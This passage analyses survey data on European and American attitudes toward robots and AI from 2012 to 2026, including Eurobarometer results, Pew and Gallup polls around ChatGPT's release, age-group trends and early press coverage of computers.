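Gnambs and Appel analysed the first three surveys together. They left out Croatia so that the same 27 countries appeared each time, leaving 80,396 respondents. They scored general approval from three questions: whether respondents had a positive view of robots, thought them good for society, and thought them necessary for work that is too hard or dangerous for people. Each answer counted from 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 9. Respondents also rated, from 0 to 9, how comfortable they would feel with a robot in particular situations.

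With samples this large, even a trivial difference is statistically significant. Gnambs and Appel therefore concentrated on the effect size d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. A d of about 0.2 is small. Average approval fell from 6.20 to 5.79, and the standard deviation was about 1.9, so

d = (5.79 − 6.20) / 1.93 ≈ −0.21

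| Average score, 0 to 9 | 2012 | 2014 | 2017 | Change (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General approval of robots | 6.20 | 6.01 | 5.79 | −0.21 |
| Comfort with a robot assisting at work | 5.09 | 5.00 | 4.17 | −0.30 |
| Comfort with surgery by a robot | 2.90 | 2.99 | 3.19 | +0.09 |
| Comfort with robots helping elderly people | – | 3.44 | 3.34 | −0.03 |
| Comfort with travelling in a driverless car | – | 2.71 | 2.87 | +0.05 |

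Comfort with a robot at work changed the most, falling between 2012 and 2017 (d = 0.30). If you picked one person at random from each year, the person from 2012 would be more comfortable about 58% of the time. Gnambs and Appel cite a review of field programmes designed to change people's attitudes, in which the average effect was about 0.22 and few exceeded 0.33. The fall in Europe was of similar size and happened without any such programme, although it took place over five years.

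General approval of robots fell by similar amounts before and after 2014, but about 90% of the decline in comfort with robots at work came between the end of 2014 and March 2017.

The average stayed level between 2012 and 2014, but opinion shifted more within individual countries. Robohub reports that the share of people comfortable with a robot at work fell by 19 points in Slovakia and 11 in Finland, but rose by 12 in Luxembourg and 8 in Austria. With 1,000 people in each survey, the margin of error for a national change is about 4.4 points, so most of these shifts are too large to be chance. The 5-point rise in Malta could be chance, because the samples there are about half that size.

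Over the full five years, approval fell most in some of the countries where it had been highest. It dropped by 0.41 standard deviations in Sweden and 0.28 in Denmark, but hardly changed in Italy or Portugal. In 2017 the Danes and Swedes were still far more favourable than the Greeks and the French. Differences between countries explained only about 5% of the variation in approval, and the rest was between people in the same country.

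Men were more favourable than women by 0.21, about as much as the whole five-year decline. People with three more years of education were more favourable by 0.19. Blue-collar workers were less favourable than white-collar workers by only 0.08.

Respondents' age made almost no difference to their general approval of robots, although countries with more people over 65 were somewhat more favourable. Gnambs and Appel suggest that ageing societies welcome robots because they are short of carers. The answers about care don't fit this explanation very well, because comfort with robots that help elderly people fell by about 0.06 standard deviations for each extra decade of the respondent's age, or nearly a quarter of a standard deviation between the ages of 35 and 75. If an ageing society does become keener on care robots, the enthusiasm probably comes from people who don't yet need care.

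The decline in general approval of robots from 2012 to 2014 is probably real. The share of Europeans with a positive view fell from 70% to 64%, with declines in every country except Malta, and the question did not yet cover AI. The further fall to 61% in 2017 is less certain, because interviewers that year asked what people had heard about AI before asking the general question, which may also have covered AI.

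This doubt applies less to the fall in comfort with robots at work. If talk of AI had made people generally warier in 2017, they should also have become less comfortable with robot surgeons and driverless cars, but they became slightly more comfortable with both. Unless the wording of the work question changed, that fall is the best evidence in the series that opinion really shifted.

### The approach-avoidance account

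Gnambs and Appel explain the decline with an idea from the psychologists Kurt Lewin and Neal Miller. A person who sees both good and bad in the same thing is in an approach-avoidance conflict. In Miller's model, attraction and aversion both grow as the thing gets nearer, but aversion grows faster. A technology with clear benefits and clear drawbacks should therefore be popular while it is remote and lose support as it arrives.

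A made-up example shows how this works. Suppose that for a robot that people expect in D years, the attraction is 6 − 0.2D and the worry is 8 − 0.6D:

| Years away | Attraction | Worry | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 2 | +2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0 | 6 | 8 | −2 |

The balance turns negative even though the attraction has grown throughout. Believing that the robot is coming soon is enough to cause this, even if people learn nothing new about it.

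Most Europeans liked robots in general, but many were uncomfortable with particular uses. This fits the University of Würzburg's summary of the research, which describes Europeans as fairly positive while robots remain theoretical and more critical once personal contact seems imminent. However, the general questions measured approval and the specific ones measured comfort. Since someone can approve of robot surgery as a medical advance and still dread having it, the contrast is less informative than it looks.

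Changes over time are a better test of the account, and they only partly support it. Of the machines in the survey, workplace robots probably seemed the least remote to most people, and comfort with them fell. But surgical robots and driverless cars also became less remote between 2012 and 2017, and comfort with them rose a little. Both may still have seemed remote to most Europeans in 2017, which would fit the account, but this can't be checked because nobody asked people how soon they expected each machine.

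People who have used robots, and so are closest to the technology, view them more favourably than people who haven't. In 2012, 88% of people with personal experience of robots had a positive view, compared with 68% of people without it, according to European Sources Online. Robohub's figures for 2014 are 82% and 60%. The familiarity hypothesis predicts this gap, but the gap could also arise because people who like robots are more likely to use them.

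Approval of robots fell by 6 points among people who had used one and by 8 points among those who hadn't. The share of Europeans who had used a robot rose from one in eight to one in seven. Approval was about 20 points higher among users, so this increase should have offset less than half a point of the overall decline. Bad experiences with robots can't have been the main cause of the decline, because approval also fell among people who had never used one.

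Gnambs and Appel also suggest that journalists may have made people warier by reporting that robots were about to replace workers. This would fit the late, sharp fall in comfort with robots at work and explain why people without any experience of robots changed their views. But they did not measure news coverage, and three readings are too few to show whether the coverage came before the change in attitudes.

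### Robots and the unemployment rate

Europeans' comfort with a robot at work held almost steady between 2012 and 2014, during the worst of the slump, and fell sharply by 2017, during the recovery. Unemployment in the EU averaged about 10.5% in 2012 and rose to nearly 11% in 2013, then fell to about 10% in 2014, under 8% in 2017 and about 6% in 2024. If fear of machines followed the labour market, comfort should have risen as unemployment fell.

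National figures are consistent with this. Unemployment in Portugal fell from roughly 16% to 9% between 2012 and 2017, but approval of robots there did not improve. In Sweden and Denmark, unemployment was lower throughout and fell slightly, while approval fell much more than the European average.

Gnambs and Appel expected people in countries with high unemployment to be more hostile to robots. Instead, a 5-point increase in unemployment went with approval 0.11 standard deviations higher according to their text, or about half that according to their table. Either figure is too small to matter much, and a third factor could easily produce it. When they adjusted for unemployment, age structure and other national conditions, the estimated decline from 2012 to 2017 became slightly larger (0.27 instead of 0.22), so these conditions don't account for it.

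People without jobs were not especially worried about robots at work either. They were almost exactly as comfortable as white-collar workers once Gnambs and Appel adjusted for age, sex and education. But this group doesn't represent the unemployed well, because it also includes pensioners, students and people looking after a home, who may have imagined a robot assistant with no job of their own at risk.

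Fear of future job losses may not explain the growing discomfort with robots at work. Cedefop mentions forecasts that nearly half of all jobs in advanced economies might be open to automation. If such forecasts had frightened people about jobs, the belief that robots steal jobs should have risen along with discomfort at work, but it rose by only 2 points. People may have worried instead about being watched, having to keep up with a machine or losing human company. Or so many people may already have expected job losses in 2012 that the percentage had little room to rise, while each person's worry could still become stronger.

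### Less fear for jobs, less faith in the economic benefits

Between 2017 and 2024, Europeans became less worried about job losses but also less positive about technology's effect on the economy. The share who believed that robots and AI steal jobs fell from 72% to 66%, and the share who believed that they will destroy more jobs than they create fell from 74% to 66%. The share who thought the latest digital technologies had a positive effect on the economy fell from 75% to 62%, while the share who saw a negative effect rose from 13% to 23%.

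These answers are compatible. The job statements were about robots and AI, while the economy question covered all digital technology, including smartphones and video calls. A person can also believe that machines won't cause mass unemployment but that most of the gains go to a few large companies. After years of warnings about robots, most people still had work, which may have reassured them about jobs in particular.

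Unemployment figures partly support that last explanation. In Spain, where unemployment fell from about 17% in 2017 to 11% in 2024, belief in job theft fell by 16 points. In Sweden, where unemployment rose from under 7% to over 8%, belief in job theft rose by 5 points, the largest increase in the EU. But the largest fall, 18 points, was in Germany, where unemployment was below 4% in both years.

Germany and Spain matter a great deal to the European result. They have about 19% and 11% of the EU's population, so their contribution to the change was

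0.19 × 18 + 0.11 × 16 ≈ 5 points

out of a total fall of 6. The other 25 countries, taken together, moved by only a point or two. Three countries recorded small increases.

The interview method may have contributed to these changes. Germany and Malta, which had the two largest falls in the belief that robots steal jobs, were among the five countries where pollsters conducted some interviews by video. Finland and Malta, also among the five, had two of the three largest rises in approval of robots and AI at work. People who agree to a video interview are probably more comfortable with technology than people who would only agree to an interview in person. However, Spain had no video interviews, so the method can't be the whole explanation.

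Agreement fell on every statement the Commission repeated, favourable or not, which is another reason for caution. It fell by 6 and 8 points on the two statements about jobs, by 4 on the one about careful management, and by 5 on the one saying the machines are good for society. If attitudes had simply improved, agreement with that last statement should have risen. The pattern looks more like people becoming less willing to agree with statements in general. If that willingness fell by 5 points, belief that robots steal jobs would really have fallen by about 1 point, and the view that robots are good for society would not have changed.

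The general question, which asked for a positive or negative view rather than agreement, supports this reading. The positive share rose only from 61% in 2017 to 62% in 2024, although the 2024 question asked about robots and AI in the workplace and used the new definition. That definition is unlikely to have reduced fear for jobs, since a supermarket till that replaces a cashier is a more obvious threat than a rescue robot. A change in readiness to agree can't explain the results between 2012 and 2017, when agreement that robots are good for society fell by 8 points and agreement that they steal jobs rose by 2. The earlier loss of approval is therefore much better established than the later easing of fear.

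The fall in belief in economic benefits is less likely to be noise, because it was large and that question also wasn't worded as a statement to agree with. Positive answers declined in all 27 countries, by between 3 points in Slovenia and 20 in Poland. But a change of wording would also affect every country, and the Commission points out that it altered this question. The 2017 version was about the most recent digital technologies. The 2024 version added "including Artificial Intelligence" and followed an introduction that mentioned systems for monitoring and evaluating workers.

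Positive answers fell by 13 points for the economy, 8 for society and only 5 for the respondent's own quality of life. If the new wording had made people gloomier about technology in general, all three should have fallen by similar amounts. The uneven falls could mean that people associate AI with the economy more than with their own lives, in which case the wording may still explain much of the difference. The high inflation of 2022 and 2023 might also have made people more pessimistic about anything to do with the economy. Part of the 13-point fall probably reflects a real change in attitudes, but the size of that part is unknown because the Commission did not ask a random half of the sample the old question.

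## American concern about AI before and after ChatGPT, 2021 to 2026

The last two European surveys were seven years apart, with ChatGPT's release between them, so they can't show whether it changed attitudes. American polls can date the change more closely. OpenAI released the chatbot on 30 November 2022. Pew had asked Americans about their concern and excitement over AI a year earlier, asked again twelve days after the release, and has repeated the question every summer since.

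### The jump of 2023

The full series comes from Pew Research Center (2026):

| Survey | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July and August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

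Concern hardly changed in the first year, although image generators such as DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion reached the public in 2022. It then rose by 14 points in under eight months, while the share of people equally concerned and excited fell by 10 points and the share mainly excited fell by 5. Alec Tyson of Pew called this a notable shift in public opinion (TechNewsWorld, 2023). It was notable by historical standards, because responses to most of the repeated policy questions that Page and Shapiro collected changed by less than 6 points.

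Greater awareness of AI can't explain the rise in concern in any simple way. In December 2022, 31% of people who had heard a lot about AI were more concerned than excited, compared with 39% of those who had heard a little. By August 2023, the share who had heard a lot had grown by 7 points. If the newcomers to that group had simply adopted its views, national concern would have fallen by about half a point (0.07 × 8). Instead, Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) reports that concern rose by 16 points among people who had heard a lot and by 19 among those who had heard a little. The latter were probably less likely to have tried ChatGPT, yet their views changed at least as much.

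A telephone poll helps to date the change. The Monmouth University Poll (2023) interviewed 805 adults in late January 2023, when 60% had heard of products such as ChatGPT. It asked whether computers with artificial intelligence would do society more good than harm, more harm than good, or equal amounts of both. The share expecting more harm was 41%, almost the same as the 42% in 2015 and the 39% that another firm found in 1987. If answers to Pew's question were also steady through January, the rise came between February and August. But Monmouth's margin of error was 5.7 points, so its poll could have missed the start of a rise.

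Between 1987 and 2023, the share of Americans expecting AI to do more good than harm fell from 20% to 9%, while the share expecting equal amounts of each rose from 29% to 46%. In January 2023, 55% were at least somewhat worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race, up from 44% in 2015, so some fears had grown before Pew recorded its jump in concern.

The share of American adults who thought the positives of AI in everyday life outweighed the negatives also fell, from 48% in 2021 to 38% in 2023, according to the Stevens Institute of Technology (2023). The fall was largest among people with more education and higher incomes.

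### The same months in Switzerland

Pew's question is about AI in general, so it can't show which uses people had turned against. A Swiss survey asked about particular decisions. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, questioned 1,514 adults in January and February 2022 and a separate sample of 1,488 in July and August 2023. They asked how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each of seven decisions:

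- identifying fake news on a social network
- setting an insurance premium
- granting a loan
- making a medical diagnosis
- choosing job applicants to interview
- ending a patient's therapy
- releasing a prisoner

They also asked how much control people should keep over each decision. The table averages the answers over all seven.

| Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| An AI decision is not acceptable at all | 24% | 30% |
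| An AI decision is definitely acceptable | 13% | 10% |
| Only a human should decide, without AI | 18% | 26% |
| AI can decide alone | 8% | 7% |

The paper's main chart shows that average acceptance fell significantly in four of the seven scenarios, although its results section gives the number as five. On a scale from 1 (not acceptable at all) to 5 (definitely acceptable), the average fell modestly, from 2.77 in 2022 to 2.60 in 2023, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. The effect size (d) was roughly 0.13, about two thirds of what researchers usually call small. The growth in outright rejection is easier to see because it happened at one end of the scale.

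None of the seven decisions obviously requires a chatbot. Before answering, respondents read a description of AI that listed voice assistants, self-driving cars, shopping recommendations and facial recognition, and were told to disregard the superhuman machines in films. Banks and insurers had used software for such decisions for years. If people became less willing to accept that software because of ChatGPT, they were judging older systems by ChatGPT's reputation.

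That reputation could have come from the news, since the share of Swiss news articles that mentioned AI roughly tripled. It could also have come from experience, since 45% of the 2023 sample had tried ChatGPT and some of them must have seen it make mistakes. Baumann and colleagues say their survey doesn't identify the cause.

The change also varied by gender and education. Women became significantly less accepting in five scenarios, while men did so only in the one about loans. University graduates kept roughly the same views, while people with less education grew more critical. The Stevens Institute reported the reverse pattern for education in the United States.

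### Progress without a change in the total

The share of Americans who tell Pew they are more concerned than excited about AI has stayed between 50% and 52% since August 2023. AI systems improved greatly in that time, as two tests released in the autumn of 2023 show. GPQA asks graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and people with doctorates in the subject scored about 65% on it. SWE-bench tests whether an AI model can fix real software bugs.

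| Date of test results | GPQA, a leading model | SWE-bench, a leading model | Nearest Pew survey: more concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| October and November 2023 | 39% | 2% | 52% (August 2023) |
| August and September 2024 | 78% | 33% | 51% (August 2024) |
| April and May 2025 | 83% | 73% | 50% (June 2025) |
| November 2025 | 92% | 81% | 52% (June 2026) |

The SWE-bench figure for 2023 comes from the original test, and the later ones come from a smaller, easier set of hand-checked problems, so part of the first increase reflects the change of test. Even so, models went from failing nearly every software problem to solving four in five. In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind also reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. If concern depended on what machines can do, it should have changed a great deal, rising if people found better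 machines worrying or falling if they found them reassuring.

One reason it did neither may be that most people never saw the progress. Someone who uses a chatbot to write emails won't notice that it has learned graduate chemistry. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) compares Americans' views of AI's abilities in 2023 and 2026. The share who thought AI was worse than a person fell by 7 points for driving a car, 6 for financial advice and 5 for medical advice. Most of those who changed their minds now thought AI did about as well as a person. Americans overall still rated AI below people on every task in both surveys. The public's estimate of AI's abilities therefore rose, but much more slowly than its test scores.

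People did notice AI's progress, though. In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 51% of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, and only 8% thought it was developing more slowly.

Better AI might also ease some worries and worsen others. *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), a report from the online polling firm Civiqs, sorted people's explanations of why AI is unsafe by their main concern. The largest group, 21%, mentioned mistakes and false information, which should become less of a problem as models improve. But 14% mentioned malicious use, 9% jobs and other economic effects, 8% deepfakes and impersonation, and 8% machines that escape human control. All of these could get worse with more capable models. The capability explanation therefore doesn't clearly predict whether total concern should rise or fall, so a single percentage can't easily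 refute it.

Pew's answer options could also miss a change in how strongly people feel. A person who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is terrified in 2026 would give the same answer both times. But this can't fully explain the stable results, because nearly half the public was outside the concerned group and could have moved into it, and there was no net movement in that direction.

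Concern rose once and has stayed at the higher level for three years, whereas alarm that depended only on headlines should have faded when coverage did. This fits a narrower version of the capability explanation, in which people form an opinion when they first encounter a striking new kind of machine and then keep that opinion. The broader version, in which attitudes keep changing as the machines improve, does not hold for the population as a whole.

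### Opposite movements by age

Figures for every year from McClain and Park show when the opposite trends among younger and middle-aged adults began:

| More concerned than excited | Ages 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
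| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group in 2023. After that, it rose from 39% to 55% among adults under 30, with all of the increase coming after 2024, while it fell every year among people aged 50 to 64. Adults under 30 were the least concerned group by a clear margin in 2023, but in 2026 only those over 65 were more concerned.

These movements cancel almost exactly. If the four groups make up roughly 20%, 33%, 24% and 23% of adults, the change in the total from 2023 to 2026 should be

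0.20 × 13 + 0.33 × 3 − 0.24 × 12 − 0.23 × 2 ≈ 0.2 points

which agrees with Pew's two readings of 52%.

People moving into and out of age groups can't account for much of the change. Three quarters of the 2026 under-30 group were already adults in 2023. If 42% of them had still been concerned, 94% of the newcomers would have had to be concerned to raise the group's figure to 55%. About a fifth of those aged 50 to 64 were new to that group, and most of them came from a group in which 48% had been concerned. Their arrival would have lowered the older group's figure from 59% to about 57%, but it fell to 47%. Many people in both groups must have changed their minds, unless the samples were very unrepresentative.

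The two groups also moved in different ways. People aged 50 to 64 moved to the middle answer, and the share of them who were more excited than concerned barely changed, from 7% in 2023 to 8% in 2026. Young adults became more concerned and less enthusiastic, and the share of them who were more excited fell from 19% in 2024 to 11% in 2026.

Everyone had access to the same AI systems, so the systems' abilities alone can't explain why one group grew more worried and another less, but differences in how people use them might. Civiqs found in August 2025 that 68% of people aged 18 to 34 had tried a chatbot, compared with 48% of those aged 50 to 64. If heavier users notice improvements sooner, the capability explanation would predict rising concern among the young. The timing doesn't fit this well, because young people's concern fell by 3 points between 2023 and 2024, when the GPQA score doubled.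 Civiqs also found that the most frequent users had highly positive opinions of AI, though this may be because people who like AI are more likely to use it every day.

The familiarity hypothesis fits this evidence even less well. Most young adults say they use chatbots, but according to McClain and Park, they are as likely to say the tools hurt their own creativity as to say they help it. Using AI has evidently not made young people more comfortable with it. They also became more pessimistic about jobs between 2024 and 2026, a possible reason for concern that a 60-year-old with a secure job may not share.

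### Why Gallup's series took a different path

Gallup and Bentley University ask Americans each spring whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. Their results fell and then rose, while Pew's stayed level.

| Survey | More harm than good | Equal amounts | More good than harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| April and May 2024 | 31% | 56% | 13% |
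| May 2025 | 31% | 57% | 12% |
| May 2026 | 39% | 52% | 9% |

Sampling error can't explain these changes. The margins of error in Gallup (2025) are 1.8 points for 2023, 2.1 for 2024 and 2.8 for 2025, so the 9-point fall from 2023 to 2024 is about three times the margin of error on the difference. The rise from 2025 to 2026 is also well outside the margin of error, given that Gallup (2026) interviewed 3,270 people.

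The answer options offer a partial explanation. At least half of Gallup's respondents have always chosen the middle answer, compared with well under 40% of Pew's since 2023. The questions also differ, since Gallup asks about the balance of AI's effects and Pew asks how people feel about its growing use. A woman who worries about faked videos might have told Gallup in 2023 that AI does more harm than good, then decided a year later, after a chatbot had helped her at work, that harm and good were about equal so far. She could still be more concerned than excited about AI spreading further into daily life, so her answer to Pew would not change.

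Between 2023 and 2024, the share answering "more harm" fell by 9 points, while the share choosing the middle answer rose by 6 and the share answering "more good" rose by 3, as one would expect if most people softened their views a little and few changed sides.

But a general softening should have shown up in Pew's series too. Suppose that worry about AI follows a bell curve, and that people choose the negative answer once their worry passes some point. In 2023, 40% were past that point on Gallup's question and 52% on Pew's. To bring Gallup's figure down to 31%, everyone's worry would have to fall by 0.24 standard deviations. The same fall would bring Pew's figure down to about 42%, but Pew found 51%. The difference between the two trends therefore needs a more specific explanation, such as a change mainly among people with strong worries, or a change in how people judged AI's effects but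 not in how they felt about its future.

Both pollsters report results for adults under 30, which narrows the possibilities further. If one adult in five is under 30, the figure for those 30 and over is approximately (total − 0.2 × under-30 figure) / 0.8.

| Year | Under 30: Pew, more concerned | Under 30: Gallup, more harm | 30 and over: Pew (estimate) | 30 and over: Gallup (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
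| 2023 | 42% | 30% | 55% | 43% |
| 2024 | 39% | 27% | 54% | 32% |
| 2025 | 47% | 36% | 51% | 30% |
| 2026 | 55% | 47% | 51% | 37% |

Among young adults the two series run almost parallel, with Gallup's 8 to 12 points lower throughout. Nearly all the difference in trend comes from people over 30 between 2023 and 2024, when the harm answer fell by about 11 points and concern fell by about 1. Gallup's *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also attributes most of that year's fall in the harm answer to people over 30. They may have seen little harm from AI in the year after the alarm of 2023 and so judged it less harmful, without wanting more of it than before.

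Answers to another Bentley-Gallup question moved in a similar direction but at a different time. The share of Americans who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly was 21% in 2023, 23% in 2024, 31% in 2025 and 27% in 2026. Young adults again stood out, with their trust falling from 30% to 20% between 2025 and 2026. Americans therefore became more favourable to AI in some respects after 2023, which Pew's single question did not show.

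In 2024, Gallup found that people who said they knew more about AI were generally less concerned about its effects. By 2026, the share who called themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable had grown from 64% to 70%, but the share who saw more harm than good had also grown. As with awareness in Pew's surveys, the difference between informed and uninformed people at one date did not predict how opinion changed as more people became informed.

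The most recent rise in concern looks larger in polls that give less room for a middle answer. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives, and reported no "equal" answer. The share choosing harm rose 11 points, from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, so more than half of the increase may have come from people who previously had no opinion. The rise from 2025 to 2026 was 8 points on Gallup's question and 2 points on Pew's.

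### Two longer comparisons

Research!America, a group that campaigns for medical research, asks people to choose whether AI has tremendous potential for advances that will improve their lives or poses significant risks to their quality of life through lost jobs, lost privacy or abuse of data. According to its *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026), the share choosing the risks rose from about 33% in the first survey to 49% in January 2026, while the share choosing the benefits fell from about 52% to 43%.

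The article gives inconsistent dates for the first survey, which affects how to read this result. The text and chart date it to 2020, but the chart's source note dates it to August 2023. The chart labels the survey "2020 Q3", and August is in the third quarter, so a misprinted year would explain the discrepancy. If the survey took place in 2020, the 16-point rise could have coincided with Pew's jump. If it took place in August 2023, the whole rise occurred while Pew's total did not change, and more people preferred the hopeful statement at a time when 52% told Pew they were more concerned than excited.

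That combination is possible because the two questions differ so much. A person can expect AI to bring medical advances and still feel uneasy about it. The wording also pairs a "tremendous" benefit with only "significant" risks, which may have favoured the hopeful statement every year.

The University of Wisconsin's two surveys of American attitudes toward AI were more than five years apart. Calice, Bao and colleagues (2020), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, collected their data in February and March 2020, though researchers often date the survey to 2022, when the university updated the report. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in a report with the same title, surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025. Different firms supplied the samples, and the second survey gave a longer definition of AI that mentioned machines replacing people.

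| Answer | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be at least somewhat risky for society | 76.1% | 85.6% |
| AI will be at least somewhat beneficial for society | 65.0% | 75.0% |
| AI will be at least somewhat risky for me | 62.2% | 58.5% |
| AI will be at least somewhat beneficial for me | 59.4% | 68.5% |
| I support research on AI | 53.3% | 61.2% |

The 2020 survey asked about "democratic society", a phrase that may have made people think of elections. Still, expectations of risk and benefit for society rose by about the same amount, and support for research rose too. If hope and fear are largely independent, as Lee found for computers in 1963, both could rise together without changing the result of Pew's question.

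The share who neither supported nor opposed AI research fell from 30% to 19%, which suggests that some of the change came from people forming an opinion for the first time. People became more worried about AI's effects on society. Personal risk was the exception in the table, with worry about it falling slightly, if anything.

Both projects found the youngest adults especially negative. In October 2025, 57% of Wisconsin's respondents aged 18 to 25 rated AI's risk to society at one of the two highest levels, compared with 44% of those over 65. In Pew's survey four months earlier, however, older people were more concerned than younger people. Wisconsin's sample came from a web panel, and older people who join one may be unusually comfortable with technology. The results could also differ because Wisconsin asked people to rate a risk, while Pew asked how they felt.

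Research!America's 2026 results suggest that "young adults" may be too broad a category. Among those aged 18 to 24, 60% chose the risk statement, compared with only 37% of those aged 25 to 34, the most hopeful group. If that gap is real, much of the rise among Pew's under-30s may have come from people in their late teens and early twenties.

### Studies that followed the same people

All the surveys so far compare populations at different dates. Even surveys that researchers call longitudinal may not follow individuals. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports on an American survey of 2021 and 2023 whose organisers excluded earlier participants from each new round. This prevents memories of the first questionnaire from affecting answers to the second, but it makes the survey a repeated cross-section.

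In *A four-wave longitudinal study on attitudes toward the use of AI*, Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues (2025) questioned the same 1,226 people in Finland four times between 2021 and 2024, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT. They asked about AI in 12 areas, from medicine and teaching to dating services and political decision-making. They wanted to know whether people become more favourable towards AI when technology meets three psychological needs: autonomy (acting by one's own choice), competence (feeling capable) and relatedness (feeling connected).

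Their method separates differences between people from changes within a person. In simplified form, for person i in survey t,

attitude = constant + W × (this survey's score − i's average score) + B × (i's average score) + error

Someone whose relatedness scores are 2, 2, 4 and 4 has an average of 3 and deviations of −1, −1, +1 and +1. W measures whether that person likes AI better in years when their score is above their own average. B measures whether people with high averages like AI better than people with low ones. Traits that stay fixed over the four years, such as sex or upbringing, can't produce W, because it compares each person only with themselves, but they could easily produce B and could also produce the gaps between users and non-users in the older computer surveys.

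Cvetkovic and colleagues found that people who felt more connected when using AI (relatedness) were more favourable towards it than others, and that the same person became more favourable when that feeling grew. Autonomy mattered only in some areas, and competence made no significant difference. The result for competence is hard to reconcile with the idea that people lose their fear of AI as they learn to handle it. Even the changes within the same person leave the direction of cause uncertain, since someone who has warmed to AI for another reason might then start to feel a connection with it.

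Some attitudes toward AI may rest on opinions that have little to do with machines. In *Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI*, Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 8,806 people in six European countries in three waves. Lasting differences between people in political trust, especially trust in the EU, strongly predicted whether they viewed AI positively or negatively. Similarly, in the American surveys of 1978, people who distrusted institutions were more likely to worry about privacy.

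Neither study covers Americans, so neither can show whose views changed in 2023 or why the views of young and middle-aged Americans later diverged. Pew could answer part of this by matching the responses of people in its standing panel who took both the 2022 and 2023 surveys. That would show how many went from excitement to concern and how many became more concerned after feeling both equally.

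## News coverage of AI set against the polls

American concern about AI jumped in 2023, just as AI became a constant subject in the news. That timing fits the idea that news coverage raised concern, but journalists and the public could also have been reacting to the same new AI systems.

"The media drive attitudes" can also mean two things. Coverage may affect how much people think about AI, which communication researchers call agenda-setting, or it may affect whether they are for or against it. A newspaper could easily get readers talking about AI without changing their opinion of it.

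### The "electronic brain" of 1946

The American computer scientist C. Dianne Martin argued in 1993 that the press had taught the public to see computers as thinking machines. According to *Technological failures, controversies and the myth of AI* (Ballatore and Natale, 2023), she blamed the mass media of the 1950s and 1960s for misleading metaphors and technical exaggeration. In *ENIAC* (Martin, 1995), she traced the problem to a single press conference.

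In February 1946 engineers in Philadelphia showed reporters the ENIAC, one of the first large electronic computers. It calculated the path of an artillery shell in 20 seconds, less than the 30 seconds the shell would have taken to land. Martin collected 43 newspaper articles and 5 journal articles from 1946 and 1947 and sorted the headlines by the words used for the machine. Newspapers called it a "magic brain", a robot and a "mechanical Einstein". John Mauchly, one of the ENIAC's inventors, told a reporter that it did not replace original thought, and the British physicist Douglas Hartree wrote to the London Times to object to the term "electronic brain", but journalists kept using it.

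Martin concludes that these headlines influenced public attitudes for decades. Her evidence about the public comes from surveys between 1963 and 1991, in which many people still described computers as awesome thinking machines. But the earliest survey, Lee's, took place 17 years after the press conference, and she doesn't compare people who had read such headlines with people who hadn't. By 1963 Americans could also have picked up the idea from films, advertisements, or what computers could actually do, such as calculate an artillery shell's path faster than the shell flew.

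Martin's collection of headlines may not be typical either, because it came from the files of a lawsuit between two computer companies, which included Mauchly's own papers. Even so, the headlines varied. Martin lists 11 of the 37 she prints as describing a calculator or computer, including those from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Boston Daily Globe. If headlines shaped beliefs, people who read those papers should have been less likely to imagine a brain than readers of the Philadelphia Inquirer, which announced a "wonder brain". A poll in the spring of 1946 could have tested this.

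Companies thought the "electronic brain" metaphor mattered. A Penn State article describes research by the scholar Yood, who suggests that the metaphor made people anxious by presenting the computer as faster and more efficient than they were. Makers of business machines responded with a publicity campaign, including testimony to Congress, against the idea that electronic brains destroyed jobs. But few people seem to have taken the metaphor literally in the long run. In Canada in 1971, after it had been in use for 25 years, only 14% of the public agreed that computers could think the way humans can.

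### Thirty years of the New York Times

Ethan Fast of Stanford University and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft examined a much larger body of news in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They started with more than 3 million articles that the New York Times published between January 1986 and May 2016, and kept the little over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot".

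Fast and Horvitz then paid three online workers to rate each paragraph on five-point scales for how closely it related to AI and how optimistic it was about AI's future. The workers also ticked any hopes or concerns it expressed from a list. After dropping irrelevant paragraphs, the researchers counted an article as optimistic if its average optimism rating was above the midpoint and pessimistic if it was below, so a slightly hopeful article counted as much as a very hopeful one.

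The workers nearly always agreed on whether a paragraph was about AI (97%), but less often on whether it was optimistic or pessimistic (70%). A paragraph counted as expressing a particular hope or concern if at least one worker ticked it. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on paragraphs about military uses, about a fifth of the ticks were wrong. Requiring two ticks would have removed the errors but missed 41% of the real cases.

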